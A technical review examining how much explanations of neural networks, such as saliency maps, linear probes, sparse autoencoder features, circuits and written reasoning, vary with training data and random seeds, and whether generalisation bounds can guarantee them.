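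The two-Gaussian example, where explanations do need more data, shows the same pattern. When the sample shrinks from 1,000 examples to 100, the similarity between two learned weight vectors falls from 0.91 to 0.50, while the correlation between the two classifiers' scores falls only from 0.95 to 0.66.

Training time is a possible confound in both experiments. Every network trained for 200 passes through its own subset, so with equal batch sizes, a network with 6.25% of the data trained for an eighth as many steps as one with 50%. Some of the decline may come from this shorter training.

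### Two halves of ImageNet

Ye and Farnia used much larger samples, the two disjoint sets of 500,000 ImageNet images described at the start. They also took trained networks from a public library and compared ones that differed in other ways. Two were ResNet50s with different training recipes (settings and procedures). Others had different architectures, including the more recent Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T. Top-500 overlap is the number of pixels among the 500 highest in both maps, divided by the number among the 500 highest in at least one. The smoothed maps average over 100 noisy copies of the image, with noise of 15% of the pixel range.

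| Difference between the networks, and type of map | SSIM | SSIM, smoothed | Top-500 overlap | Top-500 overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images, simple gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Training images, integrated gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Training images, Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| Recipe, simple gradient | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
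| Recipe, Grad-CAM | 0.729 | 0.754 | 0.070 | 0.165 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T, simple gradient | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, simple gradient | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

An overlap of 0.061 means the two networks share about 57 of their top 500 pixels. In a 224 × 224 image, two random sets of 500 pixels would share about 5. The simple gradient maps are therefore related, but nearly nine in ten of one network's top pixels are missing from the other's list.

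Grad-CAM has a high SSIM of 0.872, but its top-500 overlap is only 0.110, not much better than that of integrated gradients. Ye and Farnia attribute the high SSIM to the concentrated, block-like patterns of Grad-CAM maps. Two such maps look alike across most of the image even if they peak in different places.

The overlap, by contrast, probably understates the agreement. ResNet50's Grad-CAM maps have only 7 × 7 cells, each covering 1,024 pixels. The top 500 pixels therefore tend to lie within a single cell, and if two maps peak in neighbouring cells, their overlap can be close to zero. The true agreement about which part of the object matters is likely between the levels indicated by the two measures.

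Smoothing roughly doubles the overlap for the simple gradient. The overlap depends only on the order of the pixels, so this gain can't come from the shrinking of smoothed maps. It is therefore stronger evidence than the distances between maps, which both Choi and Farnia, and Ye and Farnia, also report. But smoothing slightly lowers the SSIM of Grad-CAM maps for the two halves of ImageNet, and it lowers the SSIM of integrated gradients from 0.268 to 0.242 for Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T.

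Averaging over super-pixels also raises agreement. Gong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on disjoint subsets of CIFAR-10 and found higher SSIM between the networks' maps after averaging each map over about 100 regions. Their ImageNet comparison used two EfficientNets downloaded from different software packages, so it probably tests a difference in training recipe rather than data. They also report better stability by a measure that uses the distance between maps, but averaging within fixed regions never increases this distance, so the measure could not have shown worse stability.

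Averaging seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Gong and colleagues masked random regions in 200 ImageNet images and correlated the regions' scores with the drop in the network's predicted probability. The correlation was 27.9% for simple gradient maps and 27.2% after averaging over super-pixels. Averaging over random groups of pixels lowered it to 24.1%.

### Leaving out a fifth of the data

Training two networks on disjoint subsets is a severe test, because they have no training images in common. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, used a milder test that is closer to the definition of algorithmic stability. They divided the data into five parts and trained five networks, each on a different four of them, so any two networks shared three quarters of their training images. For each image, they compared the map of the network that hadn't trained on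 it with the maps of the four that had, counting only pairs in which both networks classified the image correctly.

Fel and colleagues' score is 1/(1 + average distance), where the distance is 1 minus the absolute rank correlation. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the simple gradient scored 0.45, SmoothGrad 0.46, integrated gradients 0.58, Grad-CAM 0.72 and its variant Grad-CAM++ 0.82. These numbers can't all come from exactly the stated formula, because the distance is never above 1 and so no score should be below 0.5. The ranking may still be informative, except for integrated gradients. As Fel and colleagues point out, that method multiplies the slopes by the image, which is the same for both networks, and this raises the score whether or not the networks have learned the same thing.

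A second score, from 0 to 1, measures whether maps differ more when only one of the two networks is right than when both are. A useful explanation should change when the prediction does. The simple gradient and SmoothGrad both scored 0.15, and Grad-CAM scored 0.64.

Fel and colleagues then deliberately damaged the networks by adding noise to some of their weights or by training them with up to 30% wrong labels. Both scores fell, but results barely changed on a standard test of whether the highly scored pixels drive the network's output. That test measures only how well a map describes its own network, and a map can describe a badly trained network very well.

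The experiments also included *1-Lipschitz* networks, whose output can't change faster than their input. Limiting the spectral norm of every layer has this effect. The second score rose from 0.15 to 0.81 for the simple gradient and from 0.15 to 0.90 for SmoothGrad, but fell from 0.49 to 0.24 for Grad-CAM++. The first score also rose for every method except Grad-CAM++.

Choi and Farnia also tested the effect of the spectral norms that appear in the capacity bounds. They trained networks with different limits on these norms and found that stricter limits lowered the loss they used to measure explanation error. If that loss is a distance between maps, part of the decrease comes automatically from shrinking the gradients. Lowering each layer's spectral norm from 2 to 1 in a three-layer network cuts the greatest possible length of its gradient from 8 to 1, and two short maps are always close together.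 The rank correlations that Fel and colleagues used don't have this problem, but their comparison has a different one, because the 1-Lipschitz networks had only three convolutional layers and the ResNets had many more.

### Retraining on the same data

Networks trained on different data usually also start from different random weights and see their images in a different random order. To measure the effect of this randomness, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 ResNet18 networks on the same ten-class subset of ImageNet. All 30 had accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%.

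They then divided the length of the average gradient map by the total standard deviation across networks. This signal-to-noise ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59 in their main tests, so the noise was about twice as large as the signal. The ratio s also determines how similar two individual networks' maps are, since their expected cosine similarity is roughly

s²/(1 + s²)

This gives 0.16 for s = 0.44 and 0.26 for s = 0.59, so two networks trained on identical data have gradient maps that are only weakly similar. Much of the disagreement between networks trained on disjoint data would probably occur even if they were trained on the same data.

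Woerl and colleagues found similar problems with SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP, though Grad-CAM at the top layer was less affected. Maps were noisier in deeper networks and cleaner in wider ones, which may explain part of the advantage of the shallow 1-Lipschitz networks.

Starting every network from the same random weights raised the signal-to-noise ratio only a little, from 0.694 to 0.830, which corresponds to a rise in similarity from about 0.33 to 0.41. The random order of the images is enough to produce a different map. Using a different optimiser and step-size schedule had a comparable effect, raising the ratio from 0.59 in the main experiment to 0.79.

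Averaging the maps of many networks reduces this noise. By the same formula, two separately trained groups need 9/s² networks each, or between about 26 and 46, for their average maps to have a similarity of 0.9. Woerl and colleagues likewise found that tens of networks were enough. But if all the networks have the same training data, the average map can still depend on the peculiarities of that sample. Averaging makes an explanation repeatable for anyone who has the same dataset, but a medical researcher with one sample of patients needs an explanation that would also hold for other samples.

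Ye and Farnia's comparison of training recipes supports the view that data is one of several sources of variation. The two library ResNet50s were both trained on all of ImageNet, over twice as many images as either half. But their simple gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.150, slightly below the 0.163 for two networks with no training images in common. The SSIM was higher, at 0.201, for Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, which have different architectures. Bhusal and colleagues also kept the data fixed, and found that changing only the training procedure made the maps sparser.

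An experimenter could separate the effect of the sample from that of the random choices in training by training several networks on each of several samples. Suppose the average similarity between two networks' maps were 0.25 when the networks were trained on the same data and 0.20 when they were trained on disjoint data. If all maps have the same length, 0.20 of the squared length of a typical map would be common to all networks, 0.05 would depend on the sample, and 0.75 would depend on the random choices. More data might still help by making training less sensitive to those choices, but averaging the maps over several networks would reduce their effect with fewer resources.

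Pretraining also makes it hard to separate causes. In Choi and Farnia's pictures, some pairs of networks have Grad-CAM maps that match almost perfectly. These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, and each then made 50 passes through its own half of a smaller dataset. Choi and Farnia treat this as a case of training on more data, but the maps may match because both networks in a pair started from the same weights and 50 passes didn't move them far apart. For TinyImageNet, the pairs don't even have disjoint training data, since that dataset's images come from ImageNet.

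A fairer test would pretrain the two networks separately, on different images. Ye and Farnia's pair of networks, trained on 500,000 images each, comes close, and their Grad-CAM maps had a top-500 overlap of only 0.110.

### Disagreement and the explanation gap

These experiments often accompany theorems about the explanation gap, but they measure something else. Let A and B be the maps of two independently trained networks for the same test image, and let Ref be the average map used in the stability bounds. Then

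E‖A − B‖² = 2·E‖A − Ref‖²

because A and B vary independently around Ref. Squared disagreement on test images is therefore twice the squared error of a typical map, if the average map counts as correct. The theorems limit how much larger the error is on new images than on the training images, and this measurement covers only the new images. The untrained network from the discussion of the capacity bounds, for example, has a gap close to zero but would disagree strongly with other networks.

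Measuring the gap also requires the error on training images. Choi and Farnia examined this error only visually. They observed that networks trained on 6.25% of the data could have matching Grad-CAM maps on training images but not on test images, as would be expected if the gap were large. Fel and colleagues' design could provide a numerical estimate if it also included pairs of networks that had both trained on the image. The difference between those pairs and the ones they did compare would show how much it matters whether a network has trained on the image it explains.

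### Tests with known correct maps

Maps from different networks can agree closely and still be wrong, since they may all be misleading in the same way. Researchers can only test correctness on data for which they know the answer, and they usually have to generate that data themselves.

McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, simulated simplified brain scans of 32 × 32 pixels. Each scan belongs to one of three classes and contains small square regions of activity plus noise. Some regions are active in one class, some in two, and some in all three. Regions active in all three carry no information about the class, so a good map should ignore them. The correct map for a class is its noise-free pattern minus the average of the three patterns.

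In the simplest version of the data, the correct map is also the explanation of f*. The best classifier is linear, and the correct map is proportional to the gradient of the difference between the class's score and the average score. We can therefore compute the explanation error in Choi and Farnia's theory, which is rarely possible.

All the models classified the test scans perfectly, but the correlation between their maps and the correct ones varied widely. This was possible because the task is very easy. The noise-free patterns of two classes are 12 noise standard deviations apart, so a linear classifier whose weights point θ degrees away from the correct direction has an error rate of Φ(−6·cos θ). At 45°, it misclassifies about one scan in 90,000.

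In this problem, we can estimate the difference between two classes by subtracting their average scans. With n scans per class, the angle between the estimate and the true difference has a tangent of about 3.8/√n. About 14 scans per class bring the angle down to 45°, which is enough for nearly perfect predictions, but reducing it to 5° takes about 1,900.

McClure and colleagues had 1,000 training scans per class, enough to bring this simple estimate within about 7° of the correct direction. Their classifier that compares each scan with the class averages produced the best maps. The ordinary neural network produced worse maps from the same data, so a lack of data doesn't explain the difference. Training the network on scans with small adversarial changes improved its maps considerably.

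The advantage of simple averaging depends on the data. When the active regions moved by up to a pixel from one simulated participant to the next, the adversarially trained models produced better maps. On real scans from 965 people performing seven kinds of task, the averaging classifier had the worst maps and the lowest accuracy, 91.3%. An ordinary convolutional network was 98.4% accurate and an adversarially trained one 98.1%. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the adversarially trained network's maps were significantly better. The most accurate model, a linear network at 99.2%, didn't have the best maps. For real scans, however, the "correct" maps are only estimates from each participant's own brain activity.

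Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, reached a similar conclusion using artificial DNA sequences whose important features they knew. They compared several forms of regularisation and found that better accuracy on new data did not imply better saliency maps. They didn't find a clear trade-off either, and carefully tuned common regularisation methods could produce both high accuracy and good saliency maps. They concluded that scientists who plan to interpret a network shouldn't choose it by test accuracy alone.

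Explanation methods can also be judged by how closely their maps agree across retrained networks, but this criterion can favour the wrong method. Multiplying the gradient by the image makes two networks' maps more alike because the image is common to both. It also makes the map close to zero wherever the scan is close to zero, whatever the network has learned. In McClure and colleagues' tests on real scans, this method therefore failed to mark quiet brain regions where activity would have pointed to a different task.

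## Finite-data evidence on probes, learned features and written explanations in language models

Retraining a large language model on several data samples is usually too expensive, so researchers can rarely repeat the experiments done on image classifiers. They usually keep the model fixed and study explanations learned from a sample. The measurements below mostly show how much an explanation depends on the data used to fit it, and don't show how retraining the language model would change it.

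### Probes

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers at every layer, called its *activations*. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on these activations to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech or whether a reply is harmful. Researchers take a probe's success as evidence that the layer carries information about the property.

Success on the training examples is no evidence at all when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Take N activation vectors with 4,096 dimensions in general position, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of 4,095 or fewer others. The number of ways to label them that a linear probe can fit perfectly is

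2 · Σₖ C(N − 1, k), with k running from 0 to 4,095

where C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1. For N = 2,000, the sum covers every possible k and equals 2^1999. The formula therefore gives 2^2000, which is the number of all possible labellings. So a perfect probe exists even if the labels are coin tosses. (Equivalently, the probe has 4,096 weights with which to satisfy 2,000 equations.) With 8,192 examples, it can still fit half of all labellings.

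A held-out test detects this kind of memorising, because a probe fitted to coin tosses is right about half the time on new examples. But a probe for parts of speech can pass the test even if the layer doesn't represent any grammar. Most words in a new sentence also appear in the training sentences, so the probe can recognise each of those words and predict its usual part of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to test whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation or the probe's own ability to memorise labels. In a *control task*, every distinct word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers and about as accurate.

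Selectivity can also mislead. The prompt-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored about 94% on part-of-speech tagging and 74% on the control task. This made it the worst probe tested by selectivity, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. A high control score may partly reflect the activations, because they carry information about which word is present and the word determines its random label. Control tasks are instead designed on the assumption that only the probe can learn these labels.

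A control is most useful when it tests for a known shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into the model. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

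### How many examples a probe needs

A probe that can fit 2,000 random labels may need far fewer real ones to predict well. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on activations from a layer of Gemma-3-27B-IT to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that follow the user's instruction. The training sets contained 10 to 590 conversations written by other language models, with eight samples drawn at each size. When the prompts used to generate the conversations described the kinds of test data, high-stakes probes improved little beyond 110–170 examples. Most harmful-reply probes levelled off at 110–350, and instruction probes needed 350 or more.

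These counts exclude the separate labelled conversations on which Checkervarty checked each probe to decide when to stop training. There were between 290 and 1,908 of these, depending on the concept, so someone with only 110 labelled conversations would not have that option.

The three concepts differ mainly in how well one kind of example substitutes for another. For all three, 7 to 11 training examples of the same kind as the test examples typically achieve half of the possible gain. For high-stakes situations, the same number of mixed examples works about as well. For instruction following, it takes about five mixed examples to match one of the same kind as the test examples. For instance, a probe trained to detect unjustified refusals may not detect a reply that contradicts its source.

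*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) studies the case where examples of the target behaviour (positives) are rare but ordinary examples (negatives) are plentiful. With 1 to 10 positives, using hundreds or thousands of negatives instead of an equal number raised the average AUC of the best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, there was almost no gain. For probes trained on spam emails and tested on text messages, the effect was small and mixed even with few positives.

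AUC measures how well a probe predicts, and a probe can predict accurately while its weights still vary widely between training samples. In the two-Gaussian problem with 4,096 features, noise of standard deviation 1 in each, and class means of length 3, the direction estimated from 100 training examples is about 65° from the true one, but the AUC is already 0.96. Two probes trained on separate samples of 100 would have a cosine similarity of only 0.18 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Real activations have a more complicated structure, so these numbers are only illustrative. A researcher who wants to interpret the probe's direction, or use it to steer the model, should compare directions across samples as well as checking the AUC.

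### Features found by sparse autoencoders

A probe tests for a property that the researcher has chosen, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* learns its own list of features. It converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and reconstructs the vector by adding up one fixed direction for each non-zero number. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the list sparse. Each entry in the list is called a *latent*, and researchers try to interpret it by reading the texts that activate it.

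In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Each latent has one direction for detecting its feature and another for reconstructing it. They paired the latents one to one between the two autoencoders, separately for each type of direction, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

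The two autoencoders shared only 42% of their latents. This is still far above chance, because the best match among 32,768 random directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.15. Autoencoders with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of one run's latents appeared in no other run. Some unshared latents could still be interpreted well, so a clear description does not guarantee that a feature will reappear. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its closest match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10.

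Since the data were identical, none of this variation came from sampling. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the many local optima of the training loss. Woerl and colleagues similarly found that image classifiers retrained on the same photographs have different saliency maps.

The disagreement may look worse than it is, because different sets of directions can span the same space. For example, four perpendicular directions span the same four-dimensional space as a second set of four in which each is an equal mixture of the first four, with suitable signs. But every cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no latent would count as shared.

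In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2 from different random starts. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most latents reappeared in either nearly all runs or almost none. The unstable latents contributed little to the reconstruction, and together they occupied a similar region of activation space in each run. It may be safer to interpret that region than any single direction within it.

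### More data for the autoencoder

The amount of data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B and compared their latents with those of an autoencoder trained on 500 million. They used essentially the same test for a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose. BatchTopK and ReLU are two autoencoder designs.

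| Training vectors | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-vector reference at 5 million vectors, and very close at 25 million. As with predictions and saliency maps, good performance required much less data than a reproducible explanation.

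Training time may explain part of the rise, since Paulo and Belrose found that longer training alone increases the overlap. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each vector once. With their batches of 2,048, these statements can't both be true, because one pass takes about 2,400 steps for 5 million vectors and 244,000 for 500 million.

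The runs also seem to have started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index number, which would be very unlikely otherwise. Autoencoders with different starting weights would probably share fewer latents than the table shows.

### Theorems about recovering features

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, an autoencoder trained on a fixed fraction of it finds the same features as one trained on all of it. But they assume that training finds the best solution and that this solution has a unique set of features. The differences between random starts suggest that at least one of these assumptions fails in practice. The theorem also gives no rate, so it doesn't show how many vectors are enough.

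Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a particular training method recovers every true feature under these main assumptions:

- Each activation vector is a sum of a few true features with positive weights.
- Any two features rarely occur together. If there are n features, then among the inputs that contain one of them, the share that also contain any particular other one must be well below 1/√n.
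- The feature directions are random Gaussian vectors.
- All features are strong enough and occur about equally often.
- The autoencoder has a very large number of latents, which learn independently of one another.

With 10,000 features, 1/√n is 1%. Language easily violates this condition, since a feature for court citations would nearly always occur together with one for legal text. The theorem also requires about a million latents per true feature if each input combines three equally strong features and each latent is active on 1% of inputs, whereas three or fewer were enough in the simulations. The only explicit data requirement is at least as many activation vectors as features, which is necessary but not shown to be sufficient.

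*Dictionary Learning* (2025) shows that for activations with p dimensions, on the order of p² randomly sampled sparse vectors are enough to recover a feature matrix up to scaling. That is about 17 million vectors for p = 4,096 if the constant is 1. But the learner receives feedback from an agent that already knows the correct features. Nobody can supply such feedback for a real language model, so we can't infer from this result how much data an ordinary autoencoder needs.

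### Circuits

A *circuit* is a small set of a model's components and connections that is meant to account for one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. To find one, researchers estimate how much the model's output changes when they replace the signal along each connection with the signal from an altered input. They average these effects over a sample of inputs and keep the connections with the largest averages.

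Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated this search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, for three language tasks and three small models. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The index was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for reworded prompts.

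Resampled datasets gave less stable circuits than new ones, which is odd because two resampled datasets should differ about as much as two new ones of the same size. The averages may not be comparable. For example, Méloux and colleagues didn't reword the prompts for one of the three tasks.

More inputs can reduce the variation that comes from sampling. With the common fast approximations, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs often exceeds its mean. If the two are equal and a connection's true average effect is 5% above the cutoff, the search misses the connection about 32% of the time with 100 inputs and about 7% of the time with 1,000. But more inputs can't remove the variation that comes from the choice of method. For one model and task, changing how the search averaged and replaced signals reduced the Jaccard index to 0.09.

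Two circuits can also differ in their connections and still do the same job. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. Each circuit also worked on the words used to extract the others, although the circuits looked specialised for common or rare words. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small models trained to follow two separate rules, so the tests weren't simply too weak to find one.

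### Written explanations

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before answering, and this text can serve as an explanation of the answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested whether one model's reasoning leads other models to the same answer. They took chains of thought from five models, used another model to delete any explicit statement of the answer, and gave the rest to the other models in place of their own reasoning.

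Shared reasoning raised agreement between models' answers from 25% to 66% on 100 medical calculations, but only from 54% to 62% on 20 tasks that required inferring an instruction from examples. The deletion step may not remove every hint, since a calculation worked through to its last line nearly reveals the result.

The models also agreed more often on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B was right on 45% of the medical problems with no reasoning, but on only 26% with reasoning from the weaker OpenThinker-7B. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model by reinforcement learning. Agreement among the five models given its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, but their average accuracy stayed at about 30%. So reasoning that leads other models to agree isn't necessarily correct. The experiment also doesn't test whether the reasoning describes how the model that wrote it reached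 its answer.

The explanation gap concerns new inputs from the same distribution and usually shrinks as the sample grows. Transfer to another model or task is a different property, and more data of the original kind may not improve it. In Checkervarty's tests on real conversations, probes trained on one kind of instruction failure typically had an AUC of only 0.59 on the other kinds. Such a probe could have a gap of zero, doing equally well on its training examples and on new examples of the same kind, and still fail to transfer.

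Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained two Tulu-2 models to explain their own predictions more faithfully. An explanation counted as faithful if hiding the word it named changed the model's prediction. To build the training data, they hid one word at a time in each text and found which word, when hidden, most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. They then trained the models on 50,000 explanations built from these words.

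On new texts from the sentiment task, the share of faithful explanations rose from 12% to 30% for the smaller model and from 14% to 26% for the larger one. These scores are close to those of the constructed explanations, which reached only 34% and 30% because hiding a single word often isn't enough to change a prediction. With two classes, hiding no other single word could change the prediction more often than hiding the one that lowers confidence most. But training didn't always help. On news articles, the smaller model's score fell from 25% to 20%.

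The improvement carried over to multi-word explanations, where the smaller model's score on the sentiment task rose from 22% to 45%. Doi and colleagues also found that training a model to name the important word made it better at rewriting the text to reverse its own prediction. Their training examples for both kinds of explanation used the same influential word, so a model that has learned to find that word can use it for either.

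## What a bound can say about a particular explanation

Someone who wants to rely on an explanation usually has one trained network, one map and a limited dataset. They can use one of the theorems above to compute a guarantee from the network's weights, or they can retrain the network and measure how much the map changes. For large networks, only retraining gives a useful number, and even then much about the explanation's reliability remains uncertain.

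### Why bounds from the weights fail

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, computed a norm-based bound for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network misclassifies 5.8% of test images, but the bound on its error rate is about 4 × 10²¹ percent. Even if the norms stayed the same and the bound shrank like 1/√n, it would take more than 10³⁹ times as many training images to bring it below 100%. The bound is this large because of the product of the layers' norms. Training increases that product, since the usual training loss keeps falling as the network's scores get larger.

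More data can make such a bound worse. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on samples of about a hundred to over 30,000 images of handwritten digits. They stopped each run when the network classified 99% of its sample with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), where n is the sample size, so it shrank by a factor of about 11 when the sample grew 256-fold. Over the same range, the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and Bartlett and colleagues' bound grew by a factor of more than 40. The bounds scaled better with n when each training step averaged over more images. Choi and Farnia's capacity bound for maps (their Theorem 1) contains the same product multiplied by the sum S. On networks like these it would also grow, even as a share of the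 maximum possible length of a map.

*Uniform convergence* bounds the gap between training and test error for every classifier in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that it can fail to give a useful bound even when the class contains only the classifiers that training produces and all of them are accurate.

Their simplest example is a linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples, each with a few features that carry the signal and a million that are pure noise. Training adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its label, so the weights contain every example's noise. On a new example, the signal adds 4 to the score of the correct class, and the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, so the error rate is about 1 in 25,000.

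On a training example, the noise adds another 32 to the score, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. Reversing the sign of every noise feature in the training set gives a set exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric. But the scores become 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets all 1,000 examples wrong. A uniform bound has to cover this combination of classifier and sample too. The true error is almost zero and the error on the reversed sample is 100%, so the bound can't be much below 100%.

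The theorem concerns bounds that limit the gap in both directions, and it doesn't rule out that such bounds could work when training explicitly penalises large weights. But Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a real network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate two concentric spheres. The network did well on new points but misclassified every point in a dataset they made by moving each training point onto the other sphere.

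They don't discuss explanations, but we can work out the linear classifier's gradient, which is its weight vector. The signal part of this vector has a length of about 63 and the noise part about 179. Two classifiers trained on separate samples share the signal part but have unrelated noise parts, so the cosine similarity of their gradients is only 0.11. The noise that makes the bound fail also makes the explanation unstable. How unstable it is depends on the measure. If a single feature carries the signal, its weight is 63 while a typical noise weight is 0.18, and both classifiers rank that feature first by a wide margin.

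### Usable bounds for predictions

Some recent bounds avoid the weights altogether. In their other experiments, Bazinet and colleagues train a second network on part of the data and test it on the rest. They then count how often the two networks disagree on inputs that need no labels. Whenever the first network makes a mistake, either the second one makes a mistake too or the two disagree, so

error of the first network ≤ error of the second + rate of disagreement

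For the same ResNet18, this gives a bound of 17.4%.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, get 12.4% for a ResNet-50 with a test error of 4.3%. They train five further networks, each without a fifth of the data, and add up three rates for one of them:

- A nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the network's last layer gets 5.7% of the held-out fifth wrong.
- This classifier and the network disagree on 1.8% of those images.
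- The network and the one trained on all the data disagree on 1.2% of a separate set of images.

Statistical margins make up the remaining 3.7 points. The nearest-neighbour classifier helps with diagnosis but isn't necessary for the guarantee, because one could measure the network's error directly on the held-out fifth. The 1.2% also shows that leaving out a fifth of the data hardly changed the predictions, whereas Fel and colleagues found much larger changes in simple gradient maps when they did the same.

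These are real guarantees, but an ordinary test set gives a tighter one. For 10,000 labelled test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 5.5% on the ResNet-50's error rate, with 95% confidence.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports error bounds of about 30% to 56% for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks. For a ResNet50 with a test error of 19.1%, the bound is between 35% and 46%, depending on how the images are divided into 200 regions. I don't think these bounds hold. With the simplest division, the bound for any network is its training error plus 36.7 points. The theorem lets the network depend on the training set, so it also covers a network that has memorised random labels. With 1,000 classes, such a network can have a training error near zero, and so a bound of about 37%, but a true error of 99.9%. The proof seems to go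 wrong where it fixes the trained network but still treats the training examples as independent draws.

### The missing counterpart for explanations

Nobody seems to have published a non-vacuous bound of this kind for the explanations of a large network. Part of Bazinet and colleagues' argument carries over to explanations. By the triangle inequality, the distance between network A's map and the map of f* is at most the distance between A's and B's maps plus the distance between B's map and that of f*. An analyst can measure the first of these two distances on unlabelled inputs, but not the second, because the map of f* is unknown.

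Guarantees do exist for changes other than new training data. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) bounds how far an adversary could move a network's gradient through limited changes to the input or the weights. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) guarantees that one pixel in a smoothed map keeps scoring above another while the image changes by a limited amount. A limit on weight changes would cover retraining only if retraining moved the weights very little, but Nagarajan and Kolter found that two networks with the same starting weights and different samples ended up further apart as the samples grew. Bounds on queries are small enough to use, but they describe a single fixed network. The one that Koriche and colleagues prove in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

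A vacuous bound can still suggest what to change. The theorems for maps suggest using more data, smaller norms, smoothing and coarser features such as super-pixels. These are hypotheses to test, and the suggestion about norms needs particular care. As Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, the theorems of learning theory concern the simplicity of a whole class, and no theorem links the low norm of a single trained model to good generalisation. Limiting the norms before training restricts the class, but finding afterwards that a trained network has small norms does not.

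### Measuring agreement directly

Suppose an analyst splits a dataset into two halves, trains a network on each, and compares their maps for 1,000 held-out inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average agreement is 0.61. By Hoeffding's inequality, the one-sided 95% margin is

√(ln(20)/(2 × 1,000)) = 0.039

So with 95% confidence, the average agreement of these two networks over the whole distribution is at least 0.57.

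The inputs don't need labels if the maps explain the predicted class. But neither network must have been trained on them, and the analyst has to choose the measure of agreement beforehand. Trying ten measures and reporting the best one raises the margin to 0.051. Using a rank correlation doubles the original margin to 0.077, because it runs from −1 to 1.

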